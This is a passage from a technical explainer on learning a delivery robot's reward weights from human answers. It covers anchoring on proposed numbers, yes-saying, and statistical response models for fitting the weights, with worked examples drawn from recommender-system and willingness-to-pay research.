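The damage is greater when the robot asks a series of questions. Suppose it thinks the penalty could be anywhere from 0 to 180 and begins by asking whether it is 90 or less. She says yes, but hearing 90 has moved her estimate from 40 to 55. When the robot then asks whether the penalty is 45 or less, she says no, and the robot rules out her real value of 40. If her estimate stays at 55, further halving of the range leads the robot to 55. Had it begun by asking about 30, it would have ended at 37.

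### Rating something next to a prediction

Much of the evidence on displayed numbers comes from recommender systems, programs that predict how much a user will like a film or a product. *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (Adomavicius and colleagues, in a 2011 workshop volume edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl) describes three laboratory experiments.

In one experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and rated it from 1 to 5 stars, in half-star steps. Most of them also saw a recommender's supposed prediction of their rating, which the experimenters had randomly set to 4.5 or 1.5. Some saw the prediction before the episode and others after it. Some also read that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

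| Wording and timing | Average rating after seeing 4.5 | Average rating after seeing 1.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, before the episode | 3.48 | 2.78 | 0.70 |
| Confident, after the episode | 3.43 | 2.88 | 0.55 |
| Tentative, before the episode | 3.08 | 2.83 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The displayed ratings were 3 stars apart, and the answers in the top row were 0.70 apart, so a is 0.70 ÷ 3, or about 0.23.

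The prediction had a similar effect when people saw it after the episode, so it can't have worked only by changing how much they enjoyed the show. It seems to influence people while they are deciding on their answer. A robot would probably still influence its owner if it let her watch a delivery undisturbed and then put its proposed score next to the answer box.

With the tentative wording, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, but each group had only about 30 people. Going by the published averages and spreads, the drop from 0.70 to 0.25 is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so the wording may have helped less than the table suggests.

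For their next experiment, Adomavicius and colleagues built a working recommender that learned the tastes of 197 new people and predicted how each would rate a show they had not seen. People saw the real prediction, a number 1.5 stars too high, a number 1.5 stars too low, or no number. On average, those who saw the inflated number gave ratings 0.40 stars above the real prediction, and those who saw the deflated number gave ratings 0.12 stars below it. The inflated and deflated numbers again differed by 3 stars, and the ratings differed by 0.52, so *a* is about 0.17.

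In the last experiment, 61 people each rated 40 jokes beside predictions that the experimenters had either left alone or shifted up or down by as much as 1.5 stars. Ratings changed nearly linearly with the shift, by 0.35 stars for each star, as expected from the weighted average. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the journal version of this work, also describes the effect as continuous and linear. The correlation between the shift and a person's ratings averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so some people followed the predictions closely and others ignored them or moved the other way.

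A proposed number can also influence people when they rate something they have rated before. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley and colleagues asked users of a film recommender to re-rate films. The new ratings matched the old ones fairly well when the screen showed no prediction. When it showed a "prediction" one point above or below a user's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move toward it.

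According to a lecture from the University of Michigan, the repeated ratings were about 60 per cent consistent, and consistency rose when the displayed prediction was accurate. A designer who repeats questions to measure how noisy a person's answers are will underestimate the noise if the old number is on the screen.

### Varying the proposed price

Economists noticed a similar problem in surveys that ask people what they would pay for things without a market price, such as cleaner air. *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay* (Burone and Leitner, 2025) traces the first suspicions to the 1970s and the first systematic tests, including one by Boyle, Bishop and Welsh, to the 1980s. The basic test is to give people different opening prices and see whether their final amounts differ too.

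*Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods* (Green, Jacowitz and colleagues, 1998) asked people whether they would support a policy that cost them a certain amount, such as one to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. It then asked for the most they would pay. People shown a higher price stated higher amounts.

Green and colleagues think anchoring, not bargaining, is the likely cause of the pattern. A respondent might misstate what she would pay, perhaps to get the birds saved at someone else's expense, but the pattern was similar for factual questions, where such bargaining makes no sense.

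Their yes-or-no answers also implied higher average payments than open questions did. The extra slips described above could explain part of this difference. At prices far above what most people would pay, nearly every slip is a yes, and prices can go much further above the typical amount than below it because they can't go below zero.

Burone and Leitner's experiment was about health, which most people care about and have some experience of. They asked Spanish adults whether they would prefer their present life or perfect health with less money to spend. The first question proposed cutting their spending by 12.5, 25 or 50 per cent, chosen at random. The second question raised or lowered the cut depending on the answer, and an open question then asked for the exact amount they would give up.

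They estimated that the stated amount moved by 30 to 42 per cent of any change in the first proposal, so a was between 0.30 and 0.42. High first proposals had less effect on highly educated people and on people who said they could imagine the alternative life. Familiarity with the good evidently doesn't remove the effect, though being able to imagine the choice may weaken it.

The influence of the second proposal is harder to measure because a person who would give up a lot for her health accepts the first proposal and therefore sees a higher second one. High second proposals would go with high stated amounts even if they had no influence. To deal with this, Burone and Leitner used instrumental variables, a statistical method that let them use only the differences in the second number that do not come from the person's own preferences. They could not distinguish the second proposal's effect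 from zero, although they could have missed a small effect. This fits the earlier example, in which the robot's opening question caused the error.

Nearly a third of the 1,184 people in the analysis gave an exact amount outside the range that their two yes-or-no answers implied. The weighted average can't explain this if the first proposal is the only anchor, because it would shift a person's value once and all her later answers would agree with the shifted value. Some of these people must have made another kind of mistake or changed their minds.

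### When anchoring disappears

In some experiments, people ignore the proposed number. In *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020) had 316 people roll a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They asked each person whether she would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then what the lowest price she would accept was, under rules that made an honest answer the best one.

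Each extra €1 in the die price raised the stated price by about 2 cents, with a margin of error from a 10-cent fall to a 14-cent rise. The effect on these people was therefore clearly weaker than the effect on Burone and Leitner's respondents.

Earlier work had found a large effect with equally irrelevant numbers. In 2003, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked students whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their Social Security numbers. Students whose digits were in the top fifth then offered two to three times as much as those in the bottom fifth.

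Attempts to repeat this have given mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found no significant effect for any of six products in 2012. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear effects in new experiments, and stronger ones when the proposed prices fell within the range people might plausibly pay. They suspected that a computer's random numbers might have less influence than social security numbers, which some people believe carry information, but this did not explain the conflicting results.

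*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results. Answers given after high and low anchors differed by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, a large effect that stayed large after adjusting for unpublished studies that found no effect. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random, when people had a reward for answering well, or when the experimenters tried to counter it.

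A robot's proposal is more like a recommender's prediction than a die roll, because the owner has reason to think it contains information, perhaps from other households. Giving it some weight may therefore be sensible. Suppose she is unsure of her own value by about 10 points and thinks the robot's guess could be off by about 20, both as standard deviations. If the two errors are independent, the best weight to give the robot's guess is 10² ÷ (10² + 20²) = 0.2, close to the weight the television viewers gave the predictions.

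If the value a robot proposes influences a person's answer, the robot would be wrong to treat that answer as independent evidence, because it would count its own guess twice when fitting the reward weights.

### Telling anchoring from yes-saying

Yes-saying, unlike anchoring, changes a person's answer without changing the value she has in mind. An owner who says yes to everything will confirm that the penalty for a broken vase is 50 or less, then that it is 25 or less, and each answer moves the robot's estimate closer to 0. If the robot had asked whether the penalty was *at least* 50, the same habit would have moved the estimate towards 100.

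A company can detect a habit of saying yes by reversing the question. Suppose 60 per cent of its customers have a penalty of 50 or less, and a tenth of customers say yes to any question. If the company asks one random group whether the penalty is 50 or less, 10 + 0.9 × 60 = 64 per cent say yes. If it asks another group whether the penalty is more than 50, 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 per cent say yes. The two figures should add up to 100, but they add up to 110, and the extra 10 is the percentage who say yes to any question. Anchoring doesn't create this excess, because an error that adds a yes under one wording removes a yes under the other.

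After people respond to a proposed number, they can be asked an open question about the amount. If those who saw a higher proposal state higher amounts, the proposal has probably changed the values they have in mind, because someone who said yes only to be agreeable can still give her own number, unless she feels she has to stay consistent with her first answer.

Surveys with two prices allow a more detailed comparison. Suppose researchers want to know how many people would pay $20 for something. They can ask about $20 straight away, or after a lower or higher price. Bateman and colleagues set out what different explanations predict for an unexpected follow-up price, to which the table adds yes-saying:

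| Explanation | Yeses to $20 after a lower price | Yeses to $20 after a higher price |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the first price | Fewer than when $20 comes first | More than when $20 comes first |
| Reluctance to pay more than a price already agreed | Fewer | The same |
| Always saying yes | The same | The same |

A respondent who always says yes adds to the count of yeses wherever a price falls in the order, so changing the order does not reveal her habit. Reluctance and anchoring both reduce the number of yeses to a price that follows a lower one, and only the last column distinguishes between them. A respondent may be reluctant because she feels she has already agreed to a deal or hopes to get the lower price.

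Bateman and colleagues tested a format designed to avoid the surprise of an unexpected second price. People were told both prices at the start, asked about one, and asked about the other only if their first answer didn't already imply the second. The order of the questions still affected the answers, which Bateman and colleagues attributed to strategic behaviour. But they count it as strategic when people assume the first price they are asked about is more likely to be the real cost and move towards it, which is hard to distinguish from anchoring in practice.

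### Checking suggestions from AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how carefully 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, although these were labels, not rewards. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Beside each table was a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it, and the participant had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

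Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and the others only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68 per cent, against 66 for the others). Anyone who changes the number in an accept-or-edit question has to make the same extra effort.

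People caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits and about 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent when spotting the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions. An owner checking proposed rewards may similarly spot a missing minus sign but overlook a vase penalty that is too large or too small compared with the penalty for lateness.

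Participants who were sceptical of AI were more accurate, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct suggestions. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, so seeing errors early didn't make people more careful.

A careful reader could find the right answer for each of these figures in the table. An owner who is unsure how much she minds losing a vase has nothing to look up, so she may rely more on the suggested number.

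People miss some errors, so the rate at which they accept proposals overstates the proposer's accuracy. Suppose a model suggests 100 labels, 20 of them break the counting rules, and reviewers catch 31 per cent of those 20. The reviewers reject about 6 labels, so the model appears to be 94 per cent accurate when it is 80 per cent accurate.

Edited numbers are misleading in the same way. If an owner's real value is 40 and she changes the robot's proposal from 60 to 46, the robot appears to have been wrong by 14 points when it was wrong by 20. Under the weighted average, the apparent error is always 1 − a times the real one. At a = 0.3, the apparent squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is 49 per cent of the real one.

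Asking a second person doesn't solve this if both people see the same proposal. Suppose the owner's real penalty is 40 and her husband's is 20. After seeing the proposed 60, she says 46 and he says 32. Their answers are 14 points apart instead of 20, but both have moved away from their real penalties. Beck and colleagues warn that studies reporting high-quality labels from AI-assisted work often measure quality by this kind of agreement.

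Replacing the human reviewer with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues had eight models, none of them among the newest, grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. When the prompt presented the text as a revision and included a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4, seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average, by up to 0.7 points. On the one text used to test remedies, the shift was not reduced by making the model reason step by step or by telling it to ignore the earlier score. That instruction did help in a separate task, sorting messages into categories.

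### Reducing the pull

The surest way to keep a proposed number from influencing a person's first answer is to hide the proposal until she has given it. The robot asks for her number, records 40, then shows her its own 60 and asks whether she wants to change her answer. It should keep both answers, because if she changes hers to 46, she may have remembered what the vase cost, or the robot's number may just have influenced her.

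The drawback is that she has to think of a number unaided, and confirmation questions were supposed to save her that effort. As a compromise, the robot could hide its proposal in a randomly chosen tenth of its questions. Comparing those answers with the rest would show whether its proposals are shifting her answers.

A threshold question has to show a number, but a designer can vary the opening number at random. To take the clearest case, suppose a company uses an accept-or-edit question that proposes 20 to a random half of its customers and 60 to the rest, and all of them have a real penalty of 40. The first group answers 34 and the second answers 46. Dividing the 12-point difference in answers by the 40-point difference in proposals gives a = 0.3.

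In this example the average answer is also correct, because the two proposals happen to be equally far above and below the real value. If the company had proposed 60 and 100, the answers would have been 46 and 58, which average 52. The company can use random proposals to measure the pull wherever they are centred, but the pull cancels out only if they are centred on the real value, which the company doesn't know.

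Proposing numbers that differ from the robot's own estimates may also make its owner trust it less. *Is seeing believing?* reports that users could detect a recommender that manipulated its predictions. An owner who notices the shifts may stop taking any of the robot's proposals seriously. Small shifts are harder to notice, but the company needs more answers to measure their effect.

Admitting uncertainty, as in "My guess is 60, but I don't have much to go on," has much less of a downside. The television experiment suggests that this helps, but doesn't establish how much. Offering a range is riskier than it looks. Bateman and colleagues consider the possibility that people who see two prices anchor on a value between them. If so, "somewhere from 20 to 100" could pull the owner towards 60 just as a single guess of 60 would.

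The designer can also change how the proposal looks. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) compared ways of displaying a recommender's prediction. Every display distorted people's ratings, but graphical ones did so less than numerical ones, partly because a prediction has more influence when it is on the same scale as the answer. A robot could therefore show its guess as a shaded bar and let the owner type a number.

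*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports that anchoring vanished in two studies that changed the usual procedure. One used a visual scale, and the other had people choose between two alternatives. Both were designed to test a theory of how anchoring works, so they are only indirect evidence about displays.

Correcting the answers afterwards is tempting, because the weighted average is so easy to reverse:

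own value = (stated value − a × proposed value) ÷ (1 − a)

An answer of 46 to a proposal of 60 gives (46 − 18) ÷ 0.7 = 40, which is the owner's true value if a really is 0.3. But if she ignores the proposal and says 40, the correction turns her accurate answer into 31. If she is easily led, with an a of 0.6, she says 52 and the correction gives 49, which is still 9 points too high. Dividing by 0.7 also enlarges any random error in her answer.

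*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried this kind of repair on ratings known to be biased and found it "very problematic". This is probably because the bias varies so much between users and between items, as it did with the jokes. The paper recommends preventing the bias while people give their ratings.

Burone and Leitner also object that answering the yes-or-no questions may itself change how people respond to the open question that follows, through practice or yes-saying, so there may be no unaffected value to recover. Instead of estimating one, they calculated what each person would have said after each of the three opening proposals. They then checked whether the opening proposal changed how people ranked on a measure of well-being. Relatively few pairs changed places overall, but the changes were noticeable among people who spent similar amounts.

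A robot could run the same sort of check on its plans. Suppose the owner has changed a proposed 60 to 46, and the robot estimates that *a* is between 0 and 0.5. Her real penalty is then between 32 and 46. The route with a 5 per cent risk of breaking a vase is better than the slow one at any penalty below 60, so the robot can choose it without knowing how strongly its proposal affected her.

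## Turning the answers into reward weights

The delivery robot plans with weights, which it must infer from its owner's answers. To do this, it needs a *response model*, a formula for the probability of each answer given her true rewards. It can then look for the weights that make her answers most probable.

Suppose the robot asks about three outcomes. A delivery is worth 10 points by definition, and her real weights are still −1 for a minute of lateness and −40 for a broken vase.

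| Outcome | Minutes late | Vases broken | Real reward | What she states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −30 | −25 |
| C | 10 | 1 | −40 | −38 |

### Stated numbers

For a number question, the usual response model is

stated number = 10 + w(late) × minutes + w(vase) × vases + error

where the error follows a bell curve centred on zero. Under this model, the most probable weights are the ones that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between stated and predicted numbers. This is the method of least squares. Taking the 10 points for the delivery off each answer leaves −6, −35 and −48, and the sum of squares is smallest when

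125 × w(late) + 10 × w(vase) = −510

10 × w(late) + 2 × w(vase) = −83

The solution is about −1.27 per minute and −35.2 per vase.

These weights predict 3.7, −25.2 and −37.8, all within 0.4 points of her answers, yet the vase weight is almost 5 points off. With three answers and two weights, the only check on her consistency is whether the loss in C equals twice the loss in A plus the loss in B. By her figures, the loss in C is 48 and the sum is 47, so her answers pass easily. A close fit shows that her answers agree with one another, but they can still be wrong.

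Random error in the stated numbers doesn't bias the fitted weights, but it can make them vary widely. If the error in each number has a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard deviation is about 9 for the fitted vase weight and about 1.2 for the lateness weight, which is more than the lateness weight itself.

The same rule works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) used least squares to train networks so that the predicted rewards for all the steps in a clip added up to the clip's rating. A program generated the ratings on a scale from 1 to 10, and that scale set the zero point of the fitted rewards.

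### Yes-or-no answers

If the answers to threshold questions are free of error, each one is a hard constraint. A yes to "is it worth at least b?" means that w·f ≥ b, where w·f is short for the weighted sum of the features, including the 10 points for the delivery. A no means that w·f < b. The owner answers three such questions truthfully:

| Question | Answer | What the robot can conclude |
|---|---|---|
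| Is A worth at least 0? | Yes | A minute costs at most 2 points |
| Is B worth at least −20? | No | A vase costs more than 30 points |
| Is C worth at least −50? | Yes | Ten minutes and a vase together cost at most 60 points |

On a graph with the penalty per minute along the bottom and the penalty per vase up the side, each answer rules out everything on one side of a straight line. If the robot also assumes that lateness is never welcome, a four-sided region remains, with corners at (0, 30), (0, 60), (2, 40) and (2, 30). The true penalties, (1, 40), are inside it. An exact number would have narrowed the weights further, to a single line. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) draws the same contrast between a plain choice and a position on a slider.

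The region includes weights that give no penalty for lateness. Both of her yeses set an upper limit on the penalty per minute, and only a no about a late delivery can set a lower limit. For example, if she says no when asked whether A is worth at least 8, the penalty must be more than 0.4 points per minute.

Real answers contain mistakes, so the robot needs a probability instead of a constraint. The *probit* model uses

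P(yes) = Φ((w·f − b) ÷ σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of her error and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If σ is 10, she answers the question about A correctly 69 per cent of the time and each of the others 84 per cent of the time. All three answers are correct only 49 per cent of the time, so a robot that used hard constraints would rule out her real weights about half the time.

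The *logit* model has almost the same shape:

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·f − b) ÷ θ))

where θ plays the part of σ. It also follows from the formula Jeon and colleagues use for every kind of feedback, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its reward). With two options, the outcome itself and b points for certain, this becomes the logit curve with θ = 1/β. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the curve turns into the hard constraint.

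Three answers are too few to set the weights with such a curve alone. If the weight on lateness can't be positive, the most probable weights are 0 per minute and −45 per vase. A weight of 0 per minute makes both yes answers as likely as possible, and nothing in the answers favors a penalty for lateness. The robot needs either more answers or some prior belief about how bad a minute of lateness might be.

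Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, fit yes-or-no answers differently. They code yes as 1 and no as 0, then fit a curve by least squares, which may be a logit curve. The people they ask judge whether an action is good or bad, without a stated threshold. The main guarantee assumes that the probability of a correct answer is always at least some fixed level above one half, such as 80 per cent. Threshold questions make this assumption harder to satisfy, because they get harder to answer as the interval shrinks.

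### Match answers and round numbers

An owner who says yes to "is it worth about b, give or take h?" has a number in mind between b − h and b + h. The probability of this is

P(yes) = Φ((b + h − w·f) ÷ σ) − Φ((b − h − w·f) ÷ σ)

With σ = 10 and h = 5, she says yes to an exactly correct proposal only 38 per cent of the time, and to one that is 20 points off 6 per cent of the time. A yes is therefore good evidence for the proposed number, but a no is only weak evidence against it.

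The same formula applies to round numbers. If the owner always answers in tens, her −40 means something between −45 and −35. *Payment cards* also produce intervals, because people circle the listed amount closest to what they would pay. *OLS versus ML estimation of non-market resource values* finds that treating each interval's midpoint as an exact answer can bias the results, depending on how the card is designed. Fitting the intervals themselves avoids this. An answer at the end of a scale gives an interval that is open on one side, since the person may have wanted to go further. Wilde and colleagues therefore read a slider pushed all the way over as "at least this much better".

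A person may also say that she can't choose. Hanemann and Kanninen (1996) describe a model for this case in *The Statistical Analysis of Discrete-Response CV Data*, a guide to analysing surveys of what people would pay. The model has a band of indifference around the proposed price. She says yes if her value is above the band, no if it is below, and "don't know" if it is inside. When researchers fit the model, they can estimate the band's width from how often people say "don't know". In one data set, a band with different widths above and below the price fitted better than a symmetrical one.

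### Edited and unedited numbers

An accept-or-edit question needs a mixture of two explanations. Let c be the probability that the owner checks the proposed number b. If she checks, the number in her head scatters around

m = (1 − a) × w·f + a × b

where a is the pull of the proposal. She leaves b alone if her number is within h of it and types her own number otherwise. So

P(leaves b) = (1 − c) + c × [Φ((b + h − m) ÷ σ) − Φ((b − h − m) ÷ σ)]

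An edit to y has a probability density of c times the height at y of a bell curve centred on m.

Because of the term 1 − c, an unedited number is much weaker evidence. Suppose a is 0 and h and σ are both 5. If the person checks every proposal, she is about 500 times as likely to leave a correct one unedited as one that is 20 points off. If she checks half of them, she is only 1.7 times as likely. A designer who enters unedited numbers into a least-squares fit as though the person had typed them assumes that c is 1 and h is 0.

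### Combining answers of different kinds

Bayes' rule lets the robot use all of these answers together:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer 1 given w) × P(answer 2 given w) × ...

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose the robot is deciding between the owner's real weights, −1 and −40, and a factory guess of −3 and −20. It assumes that σ is 10 and that the pull on edited numbers is 0.2.

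| Her answer | Reward under the real weights | Reward under the factory guess | Odds in favour of the real weights change by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 4 | 5 | −5 | × 1.5 |
| B is not worth at least −20 | −30 | −10 | × 5.3 |
| C is worth about −40, give or take 5 | −40 | −40 | × 1 |
| A delivery ten minutes late is worth −4, changed from −20 | 0 | −20 | × 3.6 |

The factors multiply to about 28, so a robot that began with even odds now assigns the real weights a probability of 97 per cent. The match answer about C didn't help, because the factory guess penalises the lateness by 20 points too much and the vase by 20 too little, so the errors cancel.

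With stated numbers only, the calculation is simple. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the robot's belief about the rewards starts as a bell curve and the errors follow one too, the belief is still a bell curve after every answer. If the robot believes that a vase is worth −20, with a standard deviation of 20, and hears −40 with an error of 10, the new estimate is

−20 + 20² ÷ (20² + 10²) × (−40 + 20) = −36

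After a yes-or-no answer, the robot's belief about the weights is no longer a bell curve, so the robot has to approximate that belief or keep only the most probable weights. Jeon and colleagues note that much of the earlier work does the latter.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the errors are independent. An owner who misremembers what her vases cost will make the same mistake in every answer about a vase. Hanemann and Kanninen recount a test by Cameron and Quiggin, who allowed the value behind a person's answer to a first price to differ from the value behind her answer to a second. The two values were positively correlated, but not perfectly. Two answers in a row from one person therefore give more information than one answer, but may give less than two independent ones.

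### How proposals get into the weights

Suppose the robot uses the factory guess of −3 and −20 to propose values for A, B and C. The owner edits them, with a pull of 0.2.

| Outcome | Real reward | Proposed | Her edited answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −5 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3 |
| B | −30 | −10 | 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−10) = −26 |
| C | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Least squares gives −1.4 per minute and −36 per vase. Both are the same blend of real and proposed weights, since 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.4 and 0.8 × (−40) + 0.2 × (−20) = −36. This happens whenever the proposals all come from one set of weights and the pull is the same for every question:

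fitted weights = (1 − a) × real weights + a × proposed weights

The blended weights reproduce her three answers exactly, so the quality of the fit gives no sign that anything is wrong.

The robot can then make the error worse. With the belief described above, centred on −20 for a vase, it would have moved an independent answer of −40 to −36. If it adjusts her edited answer of −36 in the same way, it ends at −32.8, because its own guess has counted twice.

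Asking again helps if the proposals improve. Suppose the robot proposes values from its latest weights each round and refits using only the new answers. Every round then multiplies the remaining error by 0.2:

| Round | Lateness weight | Vase weight | Vase weight if the proposals never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −3 | −20 | −20 |
| 1 | −1.4 | −36 | −36 |
| 2 | −1.08 | −39.2 | −36 |
| 3 | −1.016 | −39.84 | −36 |

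With fixed proposals, the robot would still get −36 after asking a thousand times. If it updates its proposals but fits all the answers so far together, the early answers slow its progress, and its vase weight is off by 4, 2.4 and 1.8 points after the first, second and third rounds. Keeping the old answers does average out more of the random error, so it might still be the better choice when the owner's answers are noisy.

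Two things can stop the improvement. After the first round, the robot proposes 3, −26 and −40. An owner who ignores errors smaller than 5 points will leave all three unchanged, so the vase weight stays at −36. She might also keep being pulled towards the first number she saw, as Burone and Leitner's survey respondents seemed to be, and then better proposals would help little.

The robot could try to estimate how strongly its proposed number pulls the person's answer toward it, along with the reward weights, by treating that number as one more feature. This fails if the robot always proposes the number its own weights imply, because the proposals are then weighted sums of the other features, and the fit can't separate their effect from the person's preferences. To make the two separable, the robot has to shift some proposals at random.

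When the robot asks a pair of threshold questions, it can correct the second threshold. By Hanemann and Kanninen's formula, an answer about b2 after a first proposal of b1 counts as an answer about (b2 − a × b1) ÷ (1 − a). In an earlier example, an owner whose penalty was 40 heard 90 first and then wrongly answered no when asked whether it was 45 or less. With a = 0.3, her no means that the penalty is more than (45 − 27) ÷ 0.7 = 25.7, which is true.

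### What fixes the unit and the zero

The probability that the owner chooses one outcome over another depends only on the difference in their rewards divided by the spread of the errors. Adding 100 to both rewards, or doubling both the rewards and the spread, doesn't change this ratio, so the choices can't determine the zero or the unit of the reward scale. Defining a delivery as worth 10 points sets the unit, but the choices can express the other weights in that unit only if some choices trade a delivery against something else. *ResponseRank* (2025) makes the general point that values are comparable only between things that the comparisons connect.

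Thresholds stated in points can supply both. Suppose a company asks many customers about outcome B, and 84 per cent say it is worth at least −40 while 16 per cent say it is worth at least −20. On the bell curve, 84 per cent corresponds to +1 and 16 per cent to −1, so

(r + 40) ÷ σ = 1 and (r + 20) ÷ σ = −1

Subtracting gives 20 ÷ σ = 2, so σ = 10 and r = −30. With only the question about −40, the company couldn't have distinguished r = −30 with σ = 10 from r = −20 with σ = 20. Cameron and James made this point about prices in 1987. Their paper, *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys*, uses variation in the proposed amounts to estimate the spread of the errors separately from the weights.

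Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for language models. Their reward model predicts an average reward and a spread for every chatbot answer. Choices alone don't determine the level and scale of both, but knowing how likely each answer is to exceed each of two thresholds does. They train on choices and threshold labels together by adding the two measures of error. The threshold labels came from other models' scores, cut at two points in the distribution of those scores, so the unit and the zero come from the scoring model, not from a person.

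The company's σ of 10 could have two meanings. Every customer might value B at −30 and answer with an error of 10, or every customer might answer without error while their values vary by 10. One yes-or-no answer from each person isn't enough to tell these apart. Hanemann and Kanninen describe how Li and Mattsson separated them by also asking people how certain they were, from 0 to 100 per cent.

| Type of answer | Fixes the unit? | Fixes the zero? |
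|---|---|---|
| Number on a described scale | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold or match, with various proposed numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold, always with the same number | No | Only shows which outcomes are worth about that number |
| Accept-or-edit | Yes | Yes, but the weights may be a blend |
| Choice between two outcomes | No | No |
| Rating class with no stated boundaries | No | No |

Rating classes are in the last row because the fitting program has to set the boundaries between them. The method in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first rescales the predicted totals of a batch of clips to between 0 and 1. It then places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as people put there. If people rated 30 of 100 clips "bad", the clips with the 30 lowest predicted totals fall in that class, regardless of what people meant by "bad".

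Even varied thresholds fix the unit only if a point represents the same amount of reward for the person and the robot. Hanemann and Kanninen raise the equivalent problem for prices, where the spread can't be recovered if people expect the true cost to be some unknown multiple of the stated one.

### Each person's own scale

Suppose the owner's husband has the same preferences but adds 10 points to everything. He values A, B and C at 15, −20 and −30. The robot fixes the value of a punctual delivery at 10, so least squares can only account for the extra points by changing the weights. It gives −0.33 per minute and −33.3 per vase, and a vase now appears to be worth 100 minutes instead of 40.

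Replacing the 10 with a constant fitted to his answers corrects for his offset, and the same answers then give exactly −1 and −40. If he halves every number instead, the constant isn't enough, and the fit gives −0.5 and −20. The ratio is right, but the robot can't tell whether he uses smaller numbers or cares less about everything. It could ask him to rate a punctual delivery and doing nothing, which are 10 and 0 by definition, and use his ratings to work out his offset and how much he stretches or shrinks the scale. This assumes that a delivery matters as much to him as to her.

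Such differences are common when people choose their own scales. In the data released with *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), users rating a simulated robot arm used 6.2 rating classes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. Wilde and colleagues, who use a slider, account for these differences by adding one unknown for each user, the difference in reward at which that user pushes the slider all the way.

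With few answers from each person, separate scales are themselves unreliable. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, therefore pulls each person's stretch and offset towards the group average:

adjusted stretch = ω × own stretch + (1 − ω) × average stretch, with ω = τ² ÷ (τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much people's true stretches vary, and V measures the uncertainty in the estimate of this person's stretch. Suppose the average stretch is 1, τ² is 0.04, and the husband's estimated stretch is 0.5. If V is 0.09, his adjusted stretch is 0.85. If more answers reduce V to 0.01 and the estimate stays at 0.5, his adjusted stretch is 0.6.

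Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's scores was 25.5 points with one shared scale, 23.7 with a separate scale for each person, and 23.3 after the adjustment. Much of the gain came from the offsets and appeared even when Raj shuffled the predicted rewards, so the improvement came more from knowing who gives high marks than from knowing what they like. Age, education and the other personal details in the data could not replace individual scales. The method didn't always help with other language models, and with two it made predictions worse.

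The adjustment normally can't change which of two answers the system expects a person to prefer, because stretching and shifting a scale keeps its order. Raj also leaves the underlying reward model unchanged. A designer who wants better weights, and not just better predictions of scores, has to include the offsets and stretches when fitting the weights.

### Habitual yeses and plain slips

If a share q of people say yes to everything, the response model becomes

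P(yes) = q + (1 − q) × Φ((w·f − b) ÷ σ)

Hanemann and Kanninen trace this form to biology, where some animals in a poison trial die whatever the dose. Suppose q is 10 per cent among the company's customers. The yeses at −40 rise from 84 to 86 per cent, and those at −20 from 16 to 24. If the company left q out, it would estimate the vase weight at about −38 instead of −40. If it had asked about −40 and 0 instead, it would have got −32, because nearly every yes to "is a broken vase worth at least 0?" comes from habit. Extreme thresholds therefore distort the weight most when q is left out, but they are also the most useful for estimating q. With q included, the company has three unknowns, so it needs at least three different thresholds.

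People can press either yes or no by mistake. To account for this, Hanemann and Kanninen describe a model in which a fixed share of all answers is recorded the wrong way round. Without this allowance, a single accidental yes to "is B worth at least 50?" has a probability of less than one in a trillion when σ is 10, and the fit will distort the weights or inflate σ to accommodate it. If the model assumes that 5 per cent of answers are slips, that yes has a probability of about 5 per cent and has very little effect on the fit.

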